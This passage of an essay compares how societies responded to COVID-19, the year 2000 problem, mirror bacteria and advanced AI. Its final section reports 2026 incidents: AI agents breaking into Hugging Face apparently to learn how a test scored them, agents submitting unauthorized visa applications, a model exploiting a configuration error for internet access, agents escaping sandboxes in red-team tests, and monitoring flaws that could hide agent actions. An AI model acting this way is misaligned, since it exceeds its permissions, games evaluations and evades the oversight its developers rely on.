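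WHO said in March 2020 that COVID-19 was not airborne. It thought the virus spread mostly through droplets that fall to the ground within a few feet, which made handwashing and distancing seem more important than fresh air. In July, 239 scientists signed an appeal to health authorities to take airborne spread seriously. WHO and the CDC did not clearly accept that the virus was airborne until 2021, by which time schools and businesses had spent a lot on disinfecting surfaces.

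The agencies made these mistakes even though they took the problem seriously. The CDC had made testing a priority, and WHO was working on little else. But they kept to procedures and theories that had served them in smaller outbreaks, and some officials feared causing panic more than acting too late. The higher stakes gave them a reason to think harder, but also made mistakes more embarrassing to admit.

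People reasoned much better where institutions already existed to test ideas. In March 2020 British researchers began the RECOVERY trial, which randomly assigned hospital patients across the country to different treatments. By June they had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators. They also found that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump had promoted, did not help.

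### Operation Warp Speed

The vaccines are the best evidence that humanity responds well to great dangers. Within days of the release of the virus's genome, the American company Moderna had designed a vaccine based on messenger RNA (mRNA), which instructs the body's cells to make a harmless piece of the virus that the immune system learns to recognize. Large trials of this vaccine and a similar one from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech began in July. In results announced in November, both prevented about 95% of cases of illness. Britain authorized the Pfizer vaccine on December 2, less than eleven months after the genome came out. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years.

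Much of the money came from Operation Warp Speed, which the US government launched in May 2020. A company normally finishes one trial before paying for the next, and doesn't start mass production until it knows the vaccine works. Operation Warp Speed paid for these steps to overlap, so factories began making doses while the trials were still running, and the government would bear the loss if a vaccine failed. The program supported six vaccines, two using each of three technologies, and ordered hundreds of millions of doses in advance. Pfizer declined money for development but accepted an order worth $1.95 billion.

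American regulators had authorized three of the six vaccines by the end of February 2021, and they authorized a fourth in 2022. They never authorized the other two, so a government that had backed only one vaccine could easily have chosen one of those. The program had committed about $18 billion by the end of 2020. Congress spent roughly $4.6 trillion on pandemic relief, so less than half a percent went to the measure most likely to end the emergency.

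Giving people the vaccine went less smoothly than making it. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of December, but only about 3 million had received a dose by then. States had to run the vaccinations, but Congress did not give them substantial funds for this until the last days of the year.

Estimates of how many lives the vaccines saved vary widely. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London calculated in 2022 that the vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths worldwide in their first year, or 19.8 million counting deaths that governments had not attributed to COVID-19. In 2025 John Ioannidis and colleagues put the number at about 2.5 million through 2024, assuming a less deadly virus and less protective vaccines. The Commonwealth Fund, a health foundation, estimated in 2022 that the vaccines had prevented 3.2 million deaths in the United States alone.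 Dividing the program's cost by that number gives about $5,600 per life saved, leaving out the cost of later doses and of giving them. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, the cost would be about $56,000 per life, while US agencies routinely pay up to about $12 million to save one.

Developing a vaccine was also easier than it might have been. Researchers had worked on mRNA for decades, and work on MERS had shown which form of the virus's spike protein to use. By contrast, forty years of research have not produced a vaccine against HIV. Inventing a vaccine is also a single-best-effort problem, in which one successful effort is enough, so it did not require every country to cooperate.

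### Volunteers and poorer countries

Some researchers thought the vaccines could have come sooner. In an ordinary trial, tens of thousands of people receive either the vaccine or a placebo, and researchers wait to see who catches the disease. In a human challenge trial, they deliberately infect a much smaller number of volunteers. The philosopher Nir Eyal and two epidemiologists proposed challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines in March 2020, and tens of thousands of people later offered to take part. No country used a challenge trial to test the first vaccines. Britain first infected volunteers in March 2021 to study the disease, after it had already vaccinated millions of people. None of the 36 young adults who took part became seriously ill.

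The objections to an earlier challenge trial were reasonable. Doctors had no reliable treatment if a volunteer became very ill, and results from healthy young people might not have applied to the old. Growing a suitable virus and finding a safe dose took the British team months. The virus was so widespread that the ordinary trials finished in under four months, so challenge trials might have saved little time, but nobody could count on that in the spring of 2020. If Watson's estimate is right, the vaccines prevented an average of 1.2 million deaths a month in their first year, so even a small chance of having them a month earlier was very valuable. Governments were still reluctant to let a few dozen adults volunteer for the risk, even though they had ordered whole populations to stay at home.

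Supply to poorer countries was a larger failure. Rich countries obtained vaccines almost immediately and bought enough for their populations several times over, as Sangeeta Shashikant of the nonprofit Third World Network recalls in KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026). The international program COVAX planned to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 and delivered about half. Fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose by then. Watson and colleagues estimated that reaching COVAX's target of vaccinating 20% of each population would have prevented 45% more deaths in those countries than the vaccines did.

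Each rich government acted much like a planner for its own people, but a planner for the whole world would have vaccinated old people and health workers everywhere before healthy young adults anywhere.

### After the emergency

If a pandemic that costs $10 trillion happens once a century, the average loss is $100 billion a year, without counting the deaths. In 2022 WHO and the World Bank estimated that the world needed another $10.5 billion a year in international funding to prepare for pandemics. The World Bank's Pandemic Fund opened that year to help fill the gap and awarded $885 million in its first two rounds of grants, in 2023 and 2024. Other new institutions include a center in Berlin that watches for outbreaks and a program in South Africa that teaches poorer countries to make mRNA vaccines. The world is better prepared than it was in 2019, but the improvement is much smaller than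 the losses would justify.

In May 2025 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty. They reached agreement by postponing the hardest question, which is what countries should receive in return for sharing dangerous viruses. KBIA reports that wealthy countries want scientists everywhere to have quick and easy access to samples and genetic data, as they did in January 2020. Poorer countries, which waited longer for COVID-19 vaccines, want a guarantee that they will get the vaccines developed from the data they share. Some of them would restrict the data to users who sign a contract.

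One provision of WHO's Pandemic Agreement asks manufacturers to make 20% of their production available to WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it free, according to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article hostile to the treaty. Countries cannot begin to ratify the treaty until they adopt an annex containing the rules for sharing viruses and vaccines. They missed their first deadline for the annex in May 2026. They again failed to finish it after two more weeks of talks that November and promised to complete it by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

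WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, cited a hantavirus outbreak and an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, both in 2026, when he asked countries to finish the negotiations, according to Mediafax's *Șeful OMS cere măsuri urgente după noile focare de virusuri mortale* (2026). But some delegations saw no reason to rush after the September round, "given the stakes involved," Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*. That isn't absurd, since a bad agreement could last for decades, but it shows that people can take a problem very seriously and respond by slowing down.

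The United States went further and undid part of its earlier response. In 2025 the government tried to cancel about $11 billion in pandemic-era grants to state and local health programs, though a judge blocked the cuts in the states that sued. The government also withdrew its support for Moderna's bird flu vaccine and ended 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections. In January 2026 the country left WHO. Donald Trump, who was president again, had created Operation Warp Speed during his first administration, but he had little reason to protect that achievement because voters rarely reward preparedness.

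This pattern resembles the one after SARS and, more slowly, after the Cold War. Fear prompted the effort, and much of it stopped when the fear faded, though the chance of another pandemic had not obviously fallen.

### What the pandemic suggests about AI

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna asked what the pandemic implied about a slow takeoff, in which advanced AI arrives gradually. Her post, *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, uses the researcher Paul Christiano's definition, in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Many people find a slow takeoff reassuring because it would let humanity learn from early problems, notice warnings and agree in time that the danger is real. Krakovna argued that the pandemic had offered all these opportunities and that most institutions had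 wasted them. They did not adapt the lessons of SARS to a virus that spreads without symptoms, and they failed to take cheap precautions against a well-understood risk. Many people were still comparing COVID-19 to flu in March 2020, and those who wanted early action looked hysterical. She concluded that slow takeoff might not be much safer than fast takeoff unless institutions improved.

A later comment on the post said that Britain delayed its response to the Alpha variant to avoid canceling Christmas, but that governments responded faster to Omicron. Institutions may therefore improve with practice, at least against dangers similar to ones they have recently faced.

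Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed in the Alignment Newsletter that the response had been worse than it could have been, but he did not think the response to AI would be as poor. He expected AI to raise fewer new problems than the pandemic had, governments to have longer to decide about it, and developers to be able to prevent dangerous AI systems from arising at all, which nobody can do with every virus. Shah later gave up much of the first point, because governments had also failed at problems they knew about. His second point is stronger, because most institutions took about two months to act, which was disastrous for a virus that doubled every few days but might be quick enough for a danger that grew over years. This depends on there being a clear signal of danger from AI for institutions to respond to.

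*Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (2020), published two weeks after Krakovna's post, drew the opposite lesson. It grants that planning was terrible, but points out that many pessimists had also wrongly predicted a feeble reaction. On March 1 one well-known commentator expected 190 to 760 million people to die. British government advisers were nearly certain that people would not obey a strict lockdown, but more people complied than the advisers had expected. In many countries people began staying at home before their governments told them to. The post uses the name "Morituri Nolumus Mori" effect, Latin for "we who are about to die don't want to," for people's tendency to react strongly to a close and visible danger even if they did nothing to prepare for it. Schubert commented that he had called this kind of underestimate of people's response "sleepwalk bias." Toby Ord also thought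 the response should make us more confident that people can act decisively when the stakes are high.

Some of the pessimists misjudged the virus as well as how people would respond to it. Early data suggested that 10 to 20% of infected people would need hospital care, but a later calculation for Britain put the share at 2.3%. That error doesn't explain why they expected so many more infections than occurred, or why they thought lockdowns were impossible.

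How much a strong reaction achieves depends on how hard the problem is, so the same effort can look like a success against one virus and a failure against another. R is the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. If people reduce transmission by two-thirds, an R that would otherwise be 3 falls to 1, and the outbreak neither grows nor shrinks. An R of 1.5 falls to 0.5, and the outbreak soon ends. An R of 8 falls only to about 2.7, and the disease continues to spread rapidly.

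In the United States, R stayed surprisingly close to 1 for months. *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* suggests that people were behaving like a thermostat, becoming careful when cases rose and relaxing when they fell. This response was almost literally proportional to the danger, and it kept the disease going, because people who relax as soon as a danger recedes will limit it without eliminating it. Lockdowns lowered R to between 0.6 and 0.8 in Europe and to 0.4 in Wuhan, because governments there kept restrictions in place for longer than frightened individuals would have stayed careful.

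A reader of the post pointed out that staying at home protected the person who did it as well as everyone else, so people had little temptation to free ride. This may be the most important difference from AI, because a company that stops training a dangerous AI system loses money and remains exposed to whatever its rivals build. Another reader thought a late reaction could still succeed if the groundwork existed, since leaders in a crisis adopt whatever plans respectable people have already worked out. The mRNA vaccines are an example of such groundwork, since scientists had spent decades on the technology before the pandemic.

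## Acting before any harm: the year 2000 problem and mirror bacteria

People who had paid little attention to warnings acted after the Antarctic ozone hole, the Cuban crisis and the first crowded hospitals. People acted on two other dangers before either had hurt anyone. In the 1990s, programmers repaired a great deal of software that would have misread the year 2000. Since 2024, scientists have campaigned against mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life.

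### Two missing digits

Many computer programs stored a year as its last two digits, so 1985 became 85, and 2000 would become 00, the same as 1900. In 1999, a program that worked out a pensioner's age by subtraction would get 99 − 30 = 69 for someone born in 1930. In 2000 it would get 00 − 30 = −30, and it might stop the pension or pass the wrong number to another system.

The programmers left out the first two digits to save memory. In the early 1960s, memory for a large IBM computer cost about $1 per byte, according to *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, published in 1999 by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. By 1999, a dollar bought about a million bytes, but many of the old programs were still running.

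In 1971 Robert Bemer, who helped develop the programming language COBOL, became the first to publish warnings about the problem, according to EBSCO's *Y2K "Crisis"*. In 1977 Peter de Jager, a new computer operator at IBM, pointed out the two-digit years to his managers. He later recalled that they told him to relax, since nothing would happen for another 23 years. He published a widely read warning in 1993, and large organizations began serious work around 1995.

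Governments mostly started later. The Senate set up its committee in April 1998. About 120 countries sent delegates to the United Nations' first meeting on the subject that December. John Koskinen, who led the American government's effort, thought half the delegates weren't sure why they were there. More than 170 countries attended the second meeting six months later, and by then nearly all had begun a serious national effort.

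### The bill and the checks

The Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), collects several estimates of the cost. The Commerce Department put American spending at about $100 billion, roughly $360 per person, and other estimates went as high as $225 billion. The research company IDC estimated the worldwide cost at $320 billion, and a *Newsweek* journalist estimated it at $500 billion. There was no agreed way to calculate the cost, and one common method was to count a dollar for every line of code. Some of the money bought new equipment that companies would have needed within a few years anyway.

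Nobody could inspect every program, so governments and companies relied on partial checks. Congressman Stephen Horn graded federal agencies every quarter. The Securities and Exchange Commission reminded companies that anti-fraud laws covered their statements to investors about readiness, and took action against brokers who failed to report. Congress limited the liability of firms that shared information in good faith. Industries also examined each other. Banks assessed telephone companies, which assessed power companies, because each would fail if its suppliers did.

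These checks did not reach everyone. In early 1999, more than 90% of doctors' offices and half of small and medium-sized businesses had not yet addressed the problem, according to the committee's first report.

### Prevention or waste

After midnight on January 1, 2000, people reported hundreds of faults. Some Medicare payments arrived late, some credit card companies billed customers twice, and emergency telephone lines had problems in several places. None of this caused serious disruption. Cable news commentators quickly decided the public had been duped, as Slate recalled in 2009. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, insisted the country would have had "very significant problems" if it had not acted.

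The best evidence of waste comes from the countries that spent little. Italy, Spain and Russia spent less per person than the United States, yet none had a major breakdown. IDC estimated that the United States paid 42% of the world's bill. The committee thought the country had about a quarter of the world's computers, which would mean it spent roughly twice as much per computer as everyone else. The Australian economist John Quiggin later argued that organizations could have left many systems alone and fixed whatever broke.

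The committee offered several explanations for the good results abroad:

- Other countries depended less on computers, and their systems were less interconnected.
- Those that started late could use American tools and avoid American mistakes.
- Multinational companies repaired their own foreign offices and pressed local suppliers to do the same.
- Some organizations switched to manual operation or kept extra staff ready.
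- Many turned their computers' clocks back, which only postponed the problem.

The committee also suspected that governments were hiding failures. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, told an international monitoring center that they had seen no incidents, although reliable news services had reported some. Bennett said many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to Deseret News.

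The second explanation is the strongest, because it means that some American spending also protected other countries. Hidden failures are weaker evidence, since a government cannot hide the collapse of its power grid or banks. If a country could get by on manual operation, its faults were less dangerous than many people had feared. The committee was also partly judging its own work, so it had an obvious reason to conclude that the effort was worthwhile.

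Forecasters greatly overestimated the failure rate of embedded chips, the small processors inside machines such as pipeline controls. In early 1999 they expected 2 to 3% of these chips to fail, but tests later that year suggested a rate of 0.001%, so much of the money spent checking them probably prevented very little. The case for repairing software that handled payments, pensions and billing was much stronger, because programmers could set a test computer's clock forward and see the software fail.

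Spending $100 billion also looks more reasonable from the viewpoint of someone deciding in 1998. The American economy produced about $9.6 trillion in 1999. If doing nothing carried a 10% chance of losing a tenth of one year's output, the expected loss was $96 billion, about what the country spent. That calculation supports a large effort but not every part of it, because a smaller effort focused on essential software might have prevented nearly as much damage.

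The record partly supports Schubert's use of this case as an example of sleepwalk bias. The committee says forecasters may have underestimated how much repair work other countries would do in the last two months of 1999. But they also overestimated how many chips would fail, so sleepwalk bias explains only some of their pessimism.

### What made it easy

The year 2000 problem had a deadline that nobody could dispute or move. For more than twenty years the deadline was far enough away to encourage people to wait, but in the last few years it was close enough to make further delay hard to defend.

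Programmers also knew how to fix the problem. They could store all four digits of the year, or have a program read 00 to 29, for example, as 2000 to 2029. The work was tedious and enormous, but it required no new discovery.

Most owners also bore the losses from their own failures. AT&T expected to spend $900 million, up from an earlier estimate of $300 million, according to the committee's first report. It had good reason to spend the money, because it would lose customers if its network failed. Unlike a state in the ten-state model, a company that repaired its software kept much of the benefit. It would not bear the harm its failure did to others, but the checks between industries dealt with part of that problem.

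The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations sponsored and the World Bank funded, called the result "a uniquely successful experience in international cooperation". Cooperation helped, especially in countries that started late. But it mostly involved sharing information, which is much easier than persuading countries to accept a loss for everyone's benefit.

### Why scientists fear mirror bacteria

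Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Known life builds its proteins from left-handed units and its DNA from right-handed ones. Molecules often recognize each other by shape, so the mirror image of a molecule may not fit the partners that the original fits.

A mirror bacterium would have the reverse form of every such molecule. Immune systems might fail to recognize it, and the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, warn that it could infect people, animals and plants and spread through many ecosystems. They cannot rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They also doubt that any treatment could be deployed widely enough to stop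 the bacterium.

No mirror organism exists, and according to WHO, evolution cannot turn ordinary life into one. Somebody would have to build one, which would be harder than anything biological engineers have yet done. Individual mirror molecules cannot reproduce, and some are useful in medicine.

### How the researchers changed their minds

Chemists at Purdue University briefly raised the danger in the 1990s, after another team made the first mirror-image protein, but hardly anyone followed it up. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation, and they chose mirror bacteria as a leading candidate. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who was there, said that "everybody thought this was cool" (Ornes 2026, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). He also recalled that no immunologist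 or infectious disease specialist was in the room. The foundation and government agencies in China and Germany funded early work.

The second look began outside the field. Ornes reports that in 2019 Open Philanthropy, a funder that had been compiling research on catastrophic biological risks, began paying the biologist Kevin Esvelt to study dangers that included mirror life. In 2022 Esvelt took his worries to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman consulted leading ecologists and immunologists with the same hope, but none could reassure him.

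A larger group spent late 2023 and early 2024 trying to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. Kate Adamala, a member of the group, had shared a 2019 grant to explore the technology. She became convinced the danger was real and abandoned her work on mirror cells, according to The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn* (2024). Glass said the discussions made him feel ill, because his work over the past twenty years might have helped make such a catastrophe possible.

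In December 2024, 38 scientists published their warning in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. They wrote that most of them had been skeptical at first. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed they were safe, and that funders refuse to support attempts, but they wanted research on mirror molecules to continue. They thought the ability to build a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and two of them later gave a range of 10 to 30 years in *Think Global Health*.

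This is some of the best evidence so far that higher stakes can improve reasoning. These scientists looked for experts who could prove them wrong, whereas health agencies in 2020 defended their existing theories about masks and airborne spread. But the improvement depended on one foundation funding research on the question and one researcher pursuing it. Without them, the work that began in 2019 might have continued for years before anyone asked an immunologist.

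### From warning to policy

Scientists discussed the warning at Asilomar, California, in February 2025 and at the Institut Pasteur in Paris that June, where nearly a hundred experts attended workshops on the risks and benefits, according to Institut Pasteur. Further meetings followed in Manchester and, in September 2026, in Singapore. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that an independent review by Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety supported the main findings. The review's independence matters because Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also helps to fund the nonprofit that leads work on the danger.

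The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said it would not fund research leading to a mirror microorganism. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee called for a precautionary global moratorium. In a March 2026 brief summarized by United Nations University, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board judged the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum to agree on limits.

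The US government went furthest. In July 2026, its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms. This funding ban appears in a footnote to a broader policy on dangerous biological research. Institutions that take no federal money need not comply, but the policy encourages them to adopt similar checks and says that failing to do so may affect their chances of federal funding later. Stopping all such research in the United States would require further legislation.

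No binding global ban exists, and many of the restrictions do not cover privately funded work, as organizers of the Singapore meeting point out in The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* (2026). They also say that related fields are moving quickly. Earlier in 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a non-mirror synthetic cell that could grow and divide for a few generations.

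### The doubters

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, told Ornes that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". He and others think that a broad moratorium on early research would be premature and could deprive patients of useful medicines. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas at Austin, ranked the danger at "position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports that he also expects mirror bacteria to compete poorly with ordinary ones.

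Some critics point to sugars that already occur in both left- and right-handed forms, even on disease-causing microbes. The immune system can recognize both, so reversing a molecule does not always hide it. These critics want experiments on how immune systems react to mirror molecules, which can be done without building a mirror organism. Esvelt replies that the main uncertainty is now which mirror bacterium would do the most harm, not whether the danger is real. Nobody can fully settle the question without creating a mirror bacterium.

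Most of these objections concern the size of the risk and the scope of a ban, and give little reason to build a mirror bacterium. A one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk would be worth about $4 billion to Americans alone, by the method that valued a 1-in-10,000 cut at $408 billion. Even someone who thinks the danger very unlikely could therefore support a ban on creating mirror organisms, as long as it still allowed useful research.

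Scientists disagree more about where a ban should begin. Adamala would ban one component of a mirror cell because she thinks the remaining steps would be fairly straightforward. Zhu wants to develop that component because it could make medically useful molecules more efficiently.

### The Asilomar precedent

Biologists had faced a similar choice in 1975, when they met at Asilomar to discuss recombinant DNA, the technique of putting genetic material from one organism into another. They feared that an altered microbe might escape from a laboratory, and some had already paused their experiments. The meeting led to safety rules, which the National Institutes of Health issued in June 1976. The historian Luis Campos told Ornes that the meeting, which admirers remember as a model of scientific self-government, was "incredibly messy and human", and that participants began to write guidelines only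 after lawyers mentioned liability. Recombinant DNA was too useful to give up, so scientists accepted precautions that let them continue. The disaster they feared never came, and the authorities later relaxed the rules. As with the year 2000 problem, it is uncertain how much the precautions prevented.

### How much depended on the price

The year 2000 repairs were expensive in total but worth the money to most of the companies and agencies that paid for them. Avoiding mirror bacteria requires very little sacrifice. Adamala and colleagues say that the expected benefits of making them are limited and that chemists can make mirror molecules in other ways. A few laboratories gave up a fascinating project, but no industry had to close and no country lost an advantage over its rivals. Developers of advanced AI would have to give up much more.

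The small sacrifice required only partly explains this response. Adamala and Glass turned against work that they had valued. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, synthetic biologists who described themselves as "passionate defenders" of free research supported a ban. Their example shows that some people will act on an argument before any harm occurs, even against their own ambitions.

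Mirror bacteria are a better test than the year 2000 problem of whether argument alone can prompt action, because programmers could watch a date fault happen on a test machine. The outcome is also less settled. If no mirror bacterium exists in 2034, we will learn little about whether the warnings worked, because scientists did not expect to be able to build one by then. Preventing one requires mutual restraint, but for now it is mostly the difficulty and expense of the work that hold people back. If either falls sharply, or if someone finds a profitable use for mirror bacteria, governments will need rules that also bind people who don't believe the warning.

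## Artificial intelligence, 2023 to 2026

Unlike the biologists who gave up mirror bacteria, a company that held back advanced AI would lose enormous revenue, perhaps to rivals that carried on. It is also too early to judge how much the response has changed the outcome.

Some of the highest estimates of the danger come from people who build AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI's future had a one in four chance of going "really, really badly," according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). That phrase could cover much besides extinction. In the same article, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell compares trying to build superintelligence to Russian roulette. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median answer was a 5% chance that AI would lead to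 human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Five percent of eight billion lives is 400 million, far more than COVID-19 killed. Other prominent researchers, such as Yann LeCun, dismiss the idea that AI will wipe out humanity.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks the size of the danger depends heavily on how carefully companies build AI and how societies govern it. He objects to treating the danger as a fixed number, like the odds on a throw of dice.

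### People and money

In a 2014 MIRI essay, Luke Muehlhauser counted fewer than five full-time researchers. Few experts then thought the matter urgent. In a survey he cites, the most-cited AI scientists gave a median estimate of a 50% chance that AGI would arrive by 2050.

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people were working full time on technical AI safety by 2025, and another 500 on policy and other nontechnical work. His estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100, so the field grew by about 40% a year. Muehlhauser counted a narrower kind of research, so comparing these estimates with his overstates the increase since 2014, but the increase is still very large.

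Governments spend modest sums on AI safety. Britain's AI Security Institute, probably the best-funded public body that tests advanced AI, has had about £66 million a year. Its American counterpart started with $10 million from Congress. The funder Open Philanthropy, which paid for the second look at mirror bacteria, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 2025.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures the *Financial Times* compiled after their first-quarter earnings. That was 77% more than in 2025. If each of McAleese's 1,100 people cost $300,000 a year, which is only a guess, their work would cost $330 million a year, or one dollar for every $2,200 of the four companies' planned capital spending.

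This ratio makes the neglect look worse than it is. Data centers also run search engines, online shops and ordinary business software. Safety research mostly needs salaries and computing time, and some of that computing time comes from the same data centers. McAleese's count also leaves out many people who secure and monitor AI systems inside companies, because companies rarely publish those figures. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic moved dozens of engineers late in 2026 from making its models more capable to safety, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. These transfers equal more than a tenth of McAleese's total.

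A ratio also doesn't measure how much safety work the world needs. In most runs of Charles Jones's model, the best safety budget was at least 1% of GDP. For the United States that is roughly $300 billion a year, nearly a thousand times the $330 million. Counting hidden safety work would not close that gap. But the best budget in the model is zero if spending improves safety too little, and it isn't obvious that the field could spend even $10 billion well next year. Muehlhauser concluded that if civilization is bad at this kind of problem, people should start earlier and try harder than they would on a problem they handle well.

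### The first wave and its reversal

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The following March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company paused. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

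Governments followed within months. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful systems to share their safety test results. In November, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and acknowledged that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test it. This burst of activity encouraged Matthew Barnett to forecast more. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to decide what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a system if they could not keep its risks below that level.

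Much of this did not last. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. At a summit in Paris the next month, Vice President JD Vance warned against "hand-wringing about safety," and the United States and Britain declined to sign the joint declaration. Britain's AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both kept testing models, so the change was smaller than the new names suggested. But American companies no longer had to report their test results to the federal government.

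The first wave of the response to AI rose and receded without a disaster. ChatGPT had made progress in AI visible to everyone, but people were still arguing about its future dangers. A change of president was enough to undo the federal part of the response.

### The incidents of 2026

Companies also retreated. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Like a state in the ten-state model, a company that pauses alone bears the whole burden, and its rivals may continue anyway.

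From July 11 to 13, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' cybersecurity skills and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them.

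OpenAI then began to review its agents' actions, and by late October it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that Anthropic also had incidents, including 20 incomplete visa applications that its agents submitted through the State Department's website during tests between May and August.

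Both companies slowed down for a time. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in one kind of training, and Anthropic said it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments. They succeeded in several ways, and OpenAI repaired the flaws they had found. Training resumed on October 1 after an 11-day pause, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because it did not reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests.

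Outsiders could check only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organizations had not verified the fixes.

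### Asking for a slower race

By the end of July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the possibility that AI will soon automate AI research. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, feared that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacks the tools to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask for a pause.

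Amodei took up the theme on September 12 in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate on its speed, and governments to cooperate. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

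The companies' obstacles were competition with one another and with China, the profits at stake and opposition from Trump, as Huamani and Chan (2026) explain in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. They also note that any of the companies could have slowed down at any time. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI said it would not do so in 2026 while it worked on safety.

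Like Schelling's hockey players, the companies want a rule that they are reluctant to follow alone. The statements of September 2026 are therefore consistent with both real fear and continued racing. They also count against one of Alice's predictions in Westover's dialogue. She expected commercial interest to persuade companies that their products were safe, but several now say openly that they may not be able to control what they are still building.

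### Washington, Beijing and Brussels

In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for examining the most powerful models before release, apparently because they were good at hacking, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). But he did not want to slow AI down, and after the September essay he vowed never to "stifle" it. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that Congress had almost no chance of acting before the November elections.

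On September 29 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous behavior, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and give a board committee oversight. Trump called the accord, which has no legal force, "morally binding" and described the approach as self-policing. On December 3 his officials and the companies agreed that the companies would hire auditors by the end of December and have minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

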